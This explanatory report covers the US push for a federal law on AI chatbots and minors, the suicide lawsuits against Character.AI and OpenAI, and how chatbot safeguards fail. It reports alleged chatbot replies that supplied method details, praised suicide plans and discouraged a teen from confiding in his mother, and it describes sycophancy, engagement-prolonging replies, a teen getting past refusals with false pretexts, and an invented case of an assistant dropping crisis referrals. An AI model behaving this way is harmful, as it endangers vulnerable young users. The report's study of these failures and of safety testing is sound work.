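# Children's Advocates and the Push for a Federal Law on AI Chatbots and Minors

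## What the advocates asked of Congress in November 2026

Parents, child-safety organisations and some members of the United States Congress are pushing for a federal law to restrict how companies offer chatbots to people under 18. Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer users' messages in natural language. Families have alleged in lawsuits that chatbots encouraged young people towards suicide. By November 2026 some states had passed laws in response, but Congress had passed none that dealt specifically with chatbots and minors.

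On 10 November 2026, the Christian Broadcasting Network, an evangelical broadcaster, published *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching*. In its one-line summary, the network said children's advocates were "hoping" that Congress would pass legislation to protect children from AI chatbots, but it named no organisation or bill. The report is better read as a sign of a demand that many groups were already making, separately and often for different bills, than as the launch of a joint campaign.

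The headline and the summary suggest different remedies. "Stranger danger" is an old American phrase for teaching children to be wary of adults they do not know. The headline applies it to chatbots, which makes protecting children a job for parents, while the summary gives that job to Congress. The bills are divided in the same way. Some senators want to give parents more control over children's use of chatbots, and others want to forbid companies from offering certain chatbots to children at all.

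The word "coaching" needs care because it comes from allegations, including one in the news that week. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported that a North Carolina couple alleged Gemini, running on a school-issued laptop, had "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plan. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reported that the girl had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's AI; the parents' claim concerns a mental health crisis, not a death. It is unclear whether CBN's headline refers to this case. Other families had made similar allegations earlier.

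### Chatbots, companions and assistants

Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what a user types. Developers can build quite different products from the same model. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini helps with many tasks, including homework, recipes and computer code. An AI companion simulates a lasting personal relationship. It may have a name and a personality and remember earlier conversations, and its user may think of it as a friend or romantic partner. A well-known example is Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters.

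Paediatricians worry about companion chatbots mainly because they seem human. The American Academy of Pediatrics' guide for parents, *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Kids*, describes them as human-like in voice, personality and conversational style, and warns that children and teenagers are more prone than adults to magical thinking about them. A child can come to feel that the program really understands them. The guide also notes that some of these characters can keep a conversation going for hours.

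The line between companion apps and general-purpose assistants is blurry in practice. A lonely teenager can confide in a homework assistant every night, and the assistant then does much of what a companion does. The legal definition matters because a law that covered only purpose-built companion apps would miss general-purpose assistants such as Gemini and ChatGPT. The North Carolina suit concerns Gemini, and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death is among the most widely reported, blame ChatGPT.

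McQue (2026), in the NPR investigation *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules so that some of their key products would be exempt. Her reporting covered the states, but companies would have the same incentive in Washington. Advocates who agree that Congress should act on "chatbots" may therefore still have to fight over what the word covers.

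### Who wants a law, and which law

In their November appeal, the groups repeated demands that most of them had made publicly in the spring and summer of 2026, when committees were voting on the bills.

The most visible advocates have been parents of children who died or were harmed. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that in April a group of them wrote to Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin of the Judiciary Committee and Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell of the Commerce Committee. The parents asked for strict safeguards and argued that technology companies had put profit ahead of children's safety. Some bereaved parents then attended the Judiciary Committee's vote on the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's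 office. The office wrote that these parents' children had died or harmed themselves "at the direction of" chatbots, which is a sponsor's description of the families' claims, not a finding.

Parents have also campaigned outside Congress. The Raine family was pressing for protections in California in August, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. McQue's report on state legislation features Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots.

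The GUARD Act has strong support among organisations that work against sexual exploitation. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), called Morality in Media until 2015, appealed for it jointly with RAINN, a large American organisation against sexual violence. In that statement, which it issued the day before the committee vote, NCOSE (2026) urged Congress to pass the bill quickly and "as proposed by its sponsors". The wording mattered because committee members can rewrite a bill before they vote on it. Street Grace, a charity that fights the exploitation of children, also endorsed the bill. Its *Legislative Focus For July 2026* (2026) cites the ban on companions for under-18s, the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and the bar on chatbots posing as therapists or other licensed professionals.

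NCOSE also asked the Senate to reject the KIDS Act, an online safety package that the House of Representatives had passed and that includes chatbot provisions. Movieguide's *This Legislation Protects Big Tech, Not Children, and That's a Problem* reported that the organisation wants the Senate to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) instead, because KOSA contains a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. NCOSE compares this with what the law already expects of companies that make toys, car seats and medicines. More than 100 child-safety advocates had joined the opposition to the House package. For these groups, a weak law could be worse than none, presumably because Congress would feel less pressure to return to the subject after passing one.

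Technology-accountability groups focus on online platforms more broadly and treat chatbots as one concern among several. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies harmful content online, published its requests for the rest of the session on 28 August. CCDH (2026) put first a legal duty on platforms to protect children, which it introduced with social media in mind. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for families, explicitly connects social media and chatbots. *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* recounts years of whistleblowers, hearings and lawsuits over social media, including the January 2024 hearing at which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, apologised to parents in person. Common Sense Media complains that Congress still passed no law to protect children from addictive social media, and the lawsuits over chatbots seem to the group like the start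 of the same pattern.

Conservative family groups are also alarmed, but they put more weight on parents' authority. The American Principles Project endorsed Senator Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental control of children's chatbot use. Jon Schweppe, an adviser to the group, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support Chatbot* (2026) that the bill would let parents direct what their children do online. The Bull Moose Project, also conservative, complained in the same collection that parents have almost no tools for dealing with the technology. Endorsing the CHATBOT Act does not commit a group to opposing the GUARD Act, but the bills differ on who should decide. Parental controls let a child use the product on a parent's terms, while a ban applies even if the parent would allow it.

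Some conservatives also worry about what Congress might attach to a child-safety law. In *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage*, Toscano and Hayden (2025) welcomed the House's interest in children's safety, which bereaved parents had waited years to see, but noted that the committee considering those bills had also produced a proposal for an AI moratorium, which would temporarily stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. They feared that families would get a federal law in exchange for losing the state protections they already have.

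One group, Enough Is Enough, asked only for those protections. In *EIE Urges States To Enact AI Chatbot Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026), the internet-safety organisation appealed in January to state legislatures rather than Congress. It pointed to new bills in eight states and to a New York law that requires AI companions to direct users who talk about self-harm to mental health resources. A supporter of this approach could reasonably see a federal law as a help if it sets a minimum for the states, or as a threat if it replaces what they have done.

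### How a bill passes, and why the date matters

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, it goes to a committee that covers its subject. The committee may hold hearings, and if the chair chooses to go further, it holds a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far, and a chair can stop one by leaving it off the agenda. This is why the parents addressed their April letter to the leaders of two committees. The chair's power also put Cruz in an unusual position, since he both chaired the Commerce Committee and sponsored one of the competing bills.

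After committee, the bill needs a vote on the floor of its chamber. In the House, a simple majority is normally enough, and the majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects, but a single objection forces a longer process in which supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The Senate might not take up a bill even if its cause has broad sympathy.

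The House and the Senate must pass identical text before a bill can go to the president. If they pass different bills on the same subject, as could happen with the KIDS Act and KOSA, they must agree on one version and both pass it. The president can then sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but rarely does.

All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not completed every step by then lapses, even if a committee approved it unanimously or one chamber passed it by a wide margin. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning, with committees whose membership may have changed.

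CBN's report appeared a week after the midterm elections of 3 November, when less than eight weeks of the term remained, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. CCDH had warned in August that Congress had only a few months to turn "years of hearings and promises into law". At this stage, supporters of a smaller bill usually hope that leaders will add it to a large one that Congress must pass before the year ends, such as a government funding bill. This can let a bill pass without floor time of its own, but it also moves the bargaining into private talks among a few leaders, where advocates have less influence over the wording.

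Several of the bills had advanced by the time of the appeal, including the GUARD Act in the Senate and the KIDS Act in the House.

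## The deaths and lawsuits behind the appeal

Families began suing over Character.AI in October 2024 and over ChatGPT in August 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, and Character.AI was bankrupt. None of the cases described here had reached a verdict, so most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from complaints, in which plaintiffs give their version of events before a court has tested it.

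### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI for about ten months. CBN News' *AI Warning* (2026) reported in July that his parents, Megan Garcia and Sewell Setzer Jr., remember a caring, bright teenager who loved spending time with his family.

He talked mostly with characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and one of them became a romantic and sexual partner. Garcia alleges that he withdrew from his family, gave up basketball and lost sleep. She also alleges that he told the character about his suicidal thoughts, and that it stayed in character and later raised the subject again. In their last exchange, shortly before his death, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it welcomed him. Garcia treats that reply as encouragement to die, but it did not mention death, and a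 jury might have read it either way.

Garcia's lawyers said her suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was the first wrongful-death case in the country against an AI company. She sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders. Her main claims were that the product was defectively designed and that the company was negligent and failed to warn of the product's dangers. Character.AI offered its condolences and announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. In court, it argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Google said it had not designed or managed the app.

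In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2026, but in January the parties told it they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide what part the chatbot played in Sewell's death. They did not publish the terms. News Radio 1450 WILM's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) also mentions a mediated settlement with the family of a teenager who died.

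### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide at 13 in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, has since campaigned for state legislation. Montoya and Juliana's father, Wil Peralta, sued in September 2025, after the suit over Sewell's death.

Juliana had used Character.AI for a few months and confided mostly in Hero, a character from a video game. Her parents allege that she repeatedly told Hero she was thinking of suicide. Some of Hero's replies tried to talk her out of such thoughts, but her parents complain that it kept the conversation going without directing her to a crisis service, and that the company did not alert them or anyone else. Their case does not depend on Hero having urged her to die. They also allege that other characters drew her into sexual conversations, in an app that Apple's store rated suitable from the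 age of 12.

The parents brought product liability and negligence claims similar to Garcia's. Character.AI said it cared about its users' safety and had invested heavily in it. In January 2026, the company and Google settled this case too, along with others from Texas and New York.

### Adam Raine

The best-documented case involves ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using it regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents later found the conversations on his devices, and their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), includes long extracts.

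Adam first asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and later about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he began writing about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and dog died. In December he mentioned suicide. The Raines allege that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often until after two in the morning, and that two-thirds of his conversations touched on mental health. He told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts that spring. According to the complaint, the chatbot expressed sympathy, sometimes suggested that he seek help, and then continued the conversation.

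The complaint also cites results from OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for signs of self-harm, violence and other risks. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of the messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The system gave a risk score of zero to a photograph that Adam uploaded on his last night, which the family cites as a separate failure. These figures suggest that OpenAI had the means to notice a crisis in the text of the conversations, but they do not show that an employee saw the flags.

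The family also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's total would include both replies that named a suicide prevention line and replies that explained a method, so the count alone cannot show that ChatGPT encouraged suicide.

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on seven grounds. Four allege a defective design or a failure to warn, each as both negligence and strict liability. Strict liability does not require plaintiffs to prove that a company was careless. The other three are unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a "survival" claim for harm that Adam suffered before he died. The family wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors. In an amended complaint that October, they also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam's death.

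On the day of the first filing, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that these included better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. In November 2025, the company responded to the lawsuit's claims, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blaming his "misuse" of the product.

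### The coordinated cases and Mathias Habib

*Raine* is now one of a large group of lawsuits. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also brought Garcia's case, asked California's courts to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, who can settle shared questions of evidence and law once. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and the plaintiff in a case about a murder-suicide opposed it.

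On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and listed 12 cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), though the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. He paused all the cases until a judge took charge of the group, including the Raines' suit, which they had filed months before most of the others.

Many of the people in these suits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives the ages in the five wrongful-death cases that the families' lawyers summarised. Adam was 16 and Amaurie Lacey was 17. The other three were 23, 26 and 48, so a law that protected only minors would not have covered them.

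The group of lawsuits has kept growing. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

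That report concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, who died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas he had not asked about. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father, Charbel Habib, said that "eudaimonia", the Greek idea of a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family alleges that when Mathias began to write about suicide in late March, ChatGPT romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

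His father's lawyers, at Tech Justice Law (2026), say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. In their press release, his father speaks of "a few conversations" with ChatGPT over three months, while one of the lawyers speaks of months of philosophical conversations. The full record should show how much Mathias used ChatGPT, which matters because the less he used it, the harder it may be to show that it changed his outlook. The case may also test OpenAI's later safeguards, since Mathias died eight months after the company promised to improve them.

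The Gemini lawsuit that made news the week of the November appeal concerns a girl who, unlike Sewell, Juliana, Adam and Mathias, is still alive. She may be able to give her own account if the case goes to trial.

On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, also announced separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media. Unlike the parents, a state does not have to base its whole case on what caused one person's death.

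### What "coaching" means

The word "coached" entered the public debate largely through the families' lawyers. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), Tech Justice Law's press release announcing the Raine suit, says in its headline that ChatGPT "coached" Adam. In the complaints, the word covers four different allegations, with different evidence for each.

One allegation, central to *Raine* but not featured in the same way in the Character.AI cases, is that the chatbot supplied information about how to die. The extracts in the complaint show ChatGPT answering such questions in detail, sometimes after it had refused and Adam had given a harmless reason for asking. OpenAI confirmed to NBC News in August 2025 that the logs it had seen were accurate, but said they lacked the full context. It later filed the complete transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. The dispute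 in *Raine* is therefore mostly about what the extracts leave out.

Whether the chatbots encouraged suicide is more a matter of interpretation. In the published extracts, ChatGPT described Adam's wish to die as understandable, praised the thought he had put into his plans and offered to help with a farewell letter. Those passages are hard to read as neutral. OpenAI's defence relies on other replies in which ChatGPT urged him to get help. The final messages in Sewell Setzer's case are more ambiguous, because the chatbot was playing a character in a romance and its words made sense within the story.

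The families also allege that chatbots discouraged children from telling anyone. Here too, the strongest published evidence comes from Adam's case. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT advised him not to open up to her for now, and asked him not to leave out something he hoped his family would find. But in the same conversation it offered to help him work out who was safe to talk to. The Raines quote that offer and present it as ChatGPT making itself a gatekeeper to other people, though a defence lawyer could present it as an attempt to find him help.

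Finally, the plaintiffs allege that the products did not end the conversations and that the companies did not alert a parent or an emergency service. This allegation has the strongest factual support. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The main dispute is whether the company owed users that kind of intervention. The Raines point out that OpenAI already used its technology to refuse requests for copyrighted material, and argue that it could have cut off conversations about self-harm in the same way.

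Only the first two allegations fit the everyday meaning of "coaching". Juliana Peralta's parents rely mostly on the last one, so a headline about coaching describes their case poorly. A law against encouraging suicide would cover much of what the Raines describe, but would have done little for Juliana unless it also required the company to act.

### The problem of causation

To win damages for a death, a family must show that the product helped cause it. In California, the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, though it need not be the only one. This is difficult to prove after a suicide, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and not the legal result of an earlier wrong. They have made exceptions where the defendant had a special responsibility for the person or caused the state of mind that led to the suicide. Few appeal courts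 have considered how these rules apply to chatbots.

Prior illness is the most obvious complication. Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, years before he first used it, and his parents' complaint includes that message. OpenAI relies on this history. It also argues that he had increased his dose of a medicine that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people, and that he had told ChatGPT he had reached out to people around him who did not respond. A therapist diagnosed Sewell Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder late in 2023, but by then he had been using Character.AI for more than half a year. The company could have cited the diagnosis as another explanation for his death, and his mother could have cited it as evidence that the chatbot had harmed him.

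An earlier illness does not by itself defeat these claims. The families argue that a product used by millions of teenagers will reach many who are already vulnerable, and that its makers should design it with them in mind. A chatbot may also turn a long-standing risk into an immediate one. The families have to show that the person's condition changed while they were using the chatbot. The rising number of flagged messages in Adam's case is consistent with ChatGPT having made his risk more immediate, but also with him getting worse for other reasons and telling ChatGPT about it.

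Mathias Habib's case presents the opposite difficulty. If he had no earlier troubles, the conversations stand out more as a possible cause, but a clean history is weaker evidence of this than it may seem. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that just over half of the people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition. Teenagers also hide things, especially from their parents.

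OpenAI's other main defence is that Adam broke its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, barred anyone from using it for self-harm, and forbade users to get around its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, replied that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT in the way it had programmed the product to work. The argument about age looks weak if the family is right that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam as 16. OpenAI has a stronger case that he evaded safeguards, since he did give false reasons for some questions. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT had itself suggested such a reason, and that his real purpose was plain from months of messages.

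OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines do not deny this but call the referrals perfunctory. Reading the transcripts in order could resolve some of this dispute by showing what followed each referral. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if the referrals ended dangerous conversations, while the parents' case would be stronger if ChatGPT immediately went on to give Adam the information he had asked for. The published extracts include examples where it did so, but the family's lawyers chose them.

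Before a jury can consider the families' claims, Judge Schulman may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, The San Francisco Focal reported, in which case product liability law would not apply and the families would have to prove negligence. Some plaintiffs in the coordinated cases also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal laws on manslaughter and assisting suicide, and ask the civil courts to treat the breach as proof of negligence. No prosecutor has brought such charges in these cases.

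### The parents' testimony to the Senate

On 16 September 2025, three parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Matthew Raine said ChatGPT started as his son's homework helper, then became his confidant and then his "suicide coach". He repeated the count of 1,275 mentions, which made it one of the best-known figures in the debate.

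Megan Garcia accused the companies of racing for profit at children's expense. She also told the senators that Character.AI had kept her from seeing her son's last messages by calling them confidential trade secrets. Parents who cannot get the chat records have little to put in a complaint, which helps explain why so much of the public evidence comes from one family that could unlock its son's devices.

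The third parent, a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, spoke about a son who had survived. He is autistic, and she said he had started harming himself after using Character.AI and was living in a residential treatment centre. When she sued, the company tried to move the case into private arbitration, under terms she said would have limited its liability to $100. Arbitration would also have kept the evidence out of open court.

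Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association also sent witnesses, but no chatbot company did, so nobody at the hearing contested the parents' accounts. OpenAI responded the same day, when Altman announced that the company would try to contact the parents of users under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and the danger was imminent. This partly provided the intervention that the Raines said had been missing five months earlier. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the GUARD Act the following month.

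### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with the families. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and property. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, focused on the claims over teenagers' deaths. The headline of CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* indicates that the lawsuits were only part of the company's explanation. When it filed, the company planned to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million.

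The remaining property included years of private conversations, many of them with children. On 14 October a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would need to address. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) pointed out that this filing was a notice and did not yet oppose a sale. The attorneys general said more than 20 million people used the service each month.

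In November a bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the deal depended on transferring those records without asking users for consent again. By then 42 attorneys general had followed their notice with an objection, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

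The early December auction produced a winning bid of more than $32 million, which still needed the court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the service would continue and user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The exception meets part of the states' objection, but it does not help adults who confided in the app as minors unless the company also removes what they wrote at that age.

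Character.AI's bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Anyone who says it owes them money, including a parent with a wrongful-death claim, must file a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline and share what is left with other creditors. Lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy itself, and people with injury claims are usually among the last to be paid. A family could prove its whole case and collect only a small fraction of the damages. The same would apply to any part of the January settlements that Character.AI had not yet paid, but the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still owes anything.

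The buyer is unlikely to make up the difference. The auction took place under Section 363 of the bankruptcy code, which allows a court to sell a company's property free of most earlier claims. The new owner can therefore run Character.AI without being liable for deaths that occurred under the old one, though it would still be responsible for its own conduct after the sale.

Families still have some legal options. The halt normally protects only the bankrupt company, so a new plaintiff could still sue Google or the founders if a court accepted that they shared responsibility for the product. States can generally continue cases that enforce consumer protection law, but they cannot simply collect a money penalty ahead of other creditors. Bankruptcy judges cannot try wrongful-death claims, which go to an ordinary federal court if the parties do not settle.

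Keeping the children's data from the buyer protects their privacy, but the same records are the main evidence in any future suit over what a chatbot told a child. If the company deleted them without keeping copies for the courts, parents who have not yet sued could lose the evidence they need.

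## How a chatbot conversation can turn toward self-harm

The lawsuits describe chatbots that recommended a crisis line in one reply and, the families allege, encouraged or assisted a suicidal teenager in another. This can happen without any developer intending it. Companies train chatbots to continue a conversation in ways users like, then add safeguards that must detect and redirect a small number of dangerous conversations among an enormous number of harmless ones.

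### How training can reward agreement

A language model learns from its training text to predict which word, or part of a word, comes next. To write a reply, the model uses the conversation so far to calculate how likely each possible next word is, picks one with some randomness, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers, and an hour of bleak messages can make a bleak reply more likely. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues point out in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) that nobody can guarantee how such a system will behave in a new situation.

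The developer then trains the model to act as an assistant. In one common method, people choose which of two replies they prefer. The developer uses their choices to build a scoring model, and adjusts the chatbot until its replies score higher. This makes chatbots more polite and more useful. But people often prefer replies that agree with them, so the training can also reward the chatbot for agreeing with users who are wrong, a habit researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. The company later said this was partly due to how it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

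A chatbot that agrees with a depressed teenager's belief that nobody would miss them can look kind, but this is far more dangerous than flattery about a business plan, which may cost someone money. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this pattern a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which the chatbot repeats a response that would support most people but strengthens the belief or habit keeping this user unwell. Constant reassurance, for example, may help a nervous student before an exam but make it easier for an isolated one to avoid everyone else.

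Models also give up correct answers under mild pressure. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers over several messages instead of all at once. On average, this cut the models' accuracy and their resistance to wrong suggestions by up to 30%. The experiment did not involve distressed users, but a chatbot that abandons a correct medical answer when someone suggests another may also abandon good advice when a teenager objects to it.

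### Characters, memory and reasons to keep talking

On companion apps, the model also receives a description of a character and an instruction to stay in role. It may then treat a user's statement of real intent as part of the role-play, as may have happened in Sewell Setzer's last exchange.

General-purpose assistants can also play characters. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, but answered as a partner when a tester addressed it as one. In two violent scenes, one involving a threat of self-harm, it stated a limit and then continued the story.

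A chatbot's input for each reply includes everything said earlier in the conversation, so a dark theme continues to influence its replies unless another subject displaces it. Many chatbots also store notes about a user between conversations. These notes could help a chatbot respond to something a teenager disclosed a week earlier, but *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which more personal context came with significantly more sycophancy.

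Min and colleagues tested memory over a much longer period than most researchers do. They built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 adults and had each hold 60 sessions with an assistant with memory. In two of the experiment's three versions, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety after the 30th session. Across 14,256 simulations, the assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it often failed to follow up or help plan the next steps. It also tended to recommend action before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled. The assistant ran only on Google's Gemma 4, so other products may do better or worse.

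Companies also have commercial reasons to keep users talking. OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention, but Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT often ended its replies with offers to continue, even in crisis conversations. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app asked a tester posing as a teenager to rate it. Testers saw only two break reminders across nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions split into several chats. Longer conversations give the chatbot more chances to fail and leave a teenager less time to talk to anyone else, though these findings do not show that OpenAI set out to keep suicidal users talking.

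### An invented example

Suppose a tester sends an assistant a single message in which a teenager says plainly that she wants to die. The assistant responds with sympathy, gives a crisis number and urges her to talk to an adult, so the tester records a pass.

Suppose Nora, who is 15, uses the same assistant for an essay about a novel. Over the next few weeks she mentions that she has stopped seeing her friends and that her family would have an easier time without her. The assistant sympathises, and when she first sounds desperate, it gives her the crisis number. Nora replies that the number annoys her and that these chats are the only thing that helps. The assistant apologises and does not mention the number again. Later she asks for help with a short story in which the narrator says goodbye to her family, and the assistant improves the farewell and praises its honesty.

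Many people write sad fiction, so someone who saw only Nora's request for the story would probably find nothing wrong with the reply. The request is alarming only when read with her earlier remarks, and by the time she makes it, she has already asked the assistant to stop offering help. The apology would have worried a clinician reading the whole conversation, well before Nora mentioned a story.

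### The safeguards and where they miss

*Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI posted on the day the Raines sued, describes several layers of protection. The first is refusal training. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and direct the user to help. This training works best on requests that resemble the examples a model learned from, but a teenager may hint at suicide without naming it, or present a question the model has refused as homework or fiction.

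OpenAI also acknowledged that this training can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, it said, a chatbot may correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. The company did not explain why. One likely reason is that developers have trained and tested models mostly on short exchanges, while a long conversation contains a lot of text that steers the reply away from that training.

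The next layer consists of classifiers, programs like the moderation system that flagged Adam Raine's messages. They can also block a reply. A company has to choose the score at which a classifier acts. If that score is too low, the chatbot will interrupt novelists and psychology students, and if it is too high, dangerous content will get through. OpenAI wrote that when its system failed to block content, the classifier had usually underestimated how serious it was.

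A filter can also react to the wrong signs. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by the data company Scale AI, found that one model gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations about suicide or self-harm. A test that counted only refusals would have scored all of these missing replies as safe. The model gave no reply in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user was growing more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

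A hotline message helps only if the chatbot recognises a crisis and the user acts on the message. Common Sense Media gave the same prompts to ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. In reply to those prompts, ChatGPT named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% after. The figure fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression.

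Other parts of the replies improved. ChatGPT encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult in 94% of cases, up from 87%, and the reviewers judged much of its advice clinically sound. But only 13% of its replies after the launch contained a question. Nearly all of its earlier replies to these prompts had contained one, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused these differences.

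A company can also switch a risky conversation to a safer model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would start sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before replying. This should help with difficult cases, but a program must first detect the distress, and if it misses an indirect remark, the conversation stays with the original model.

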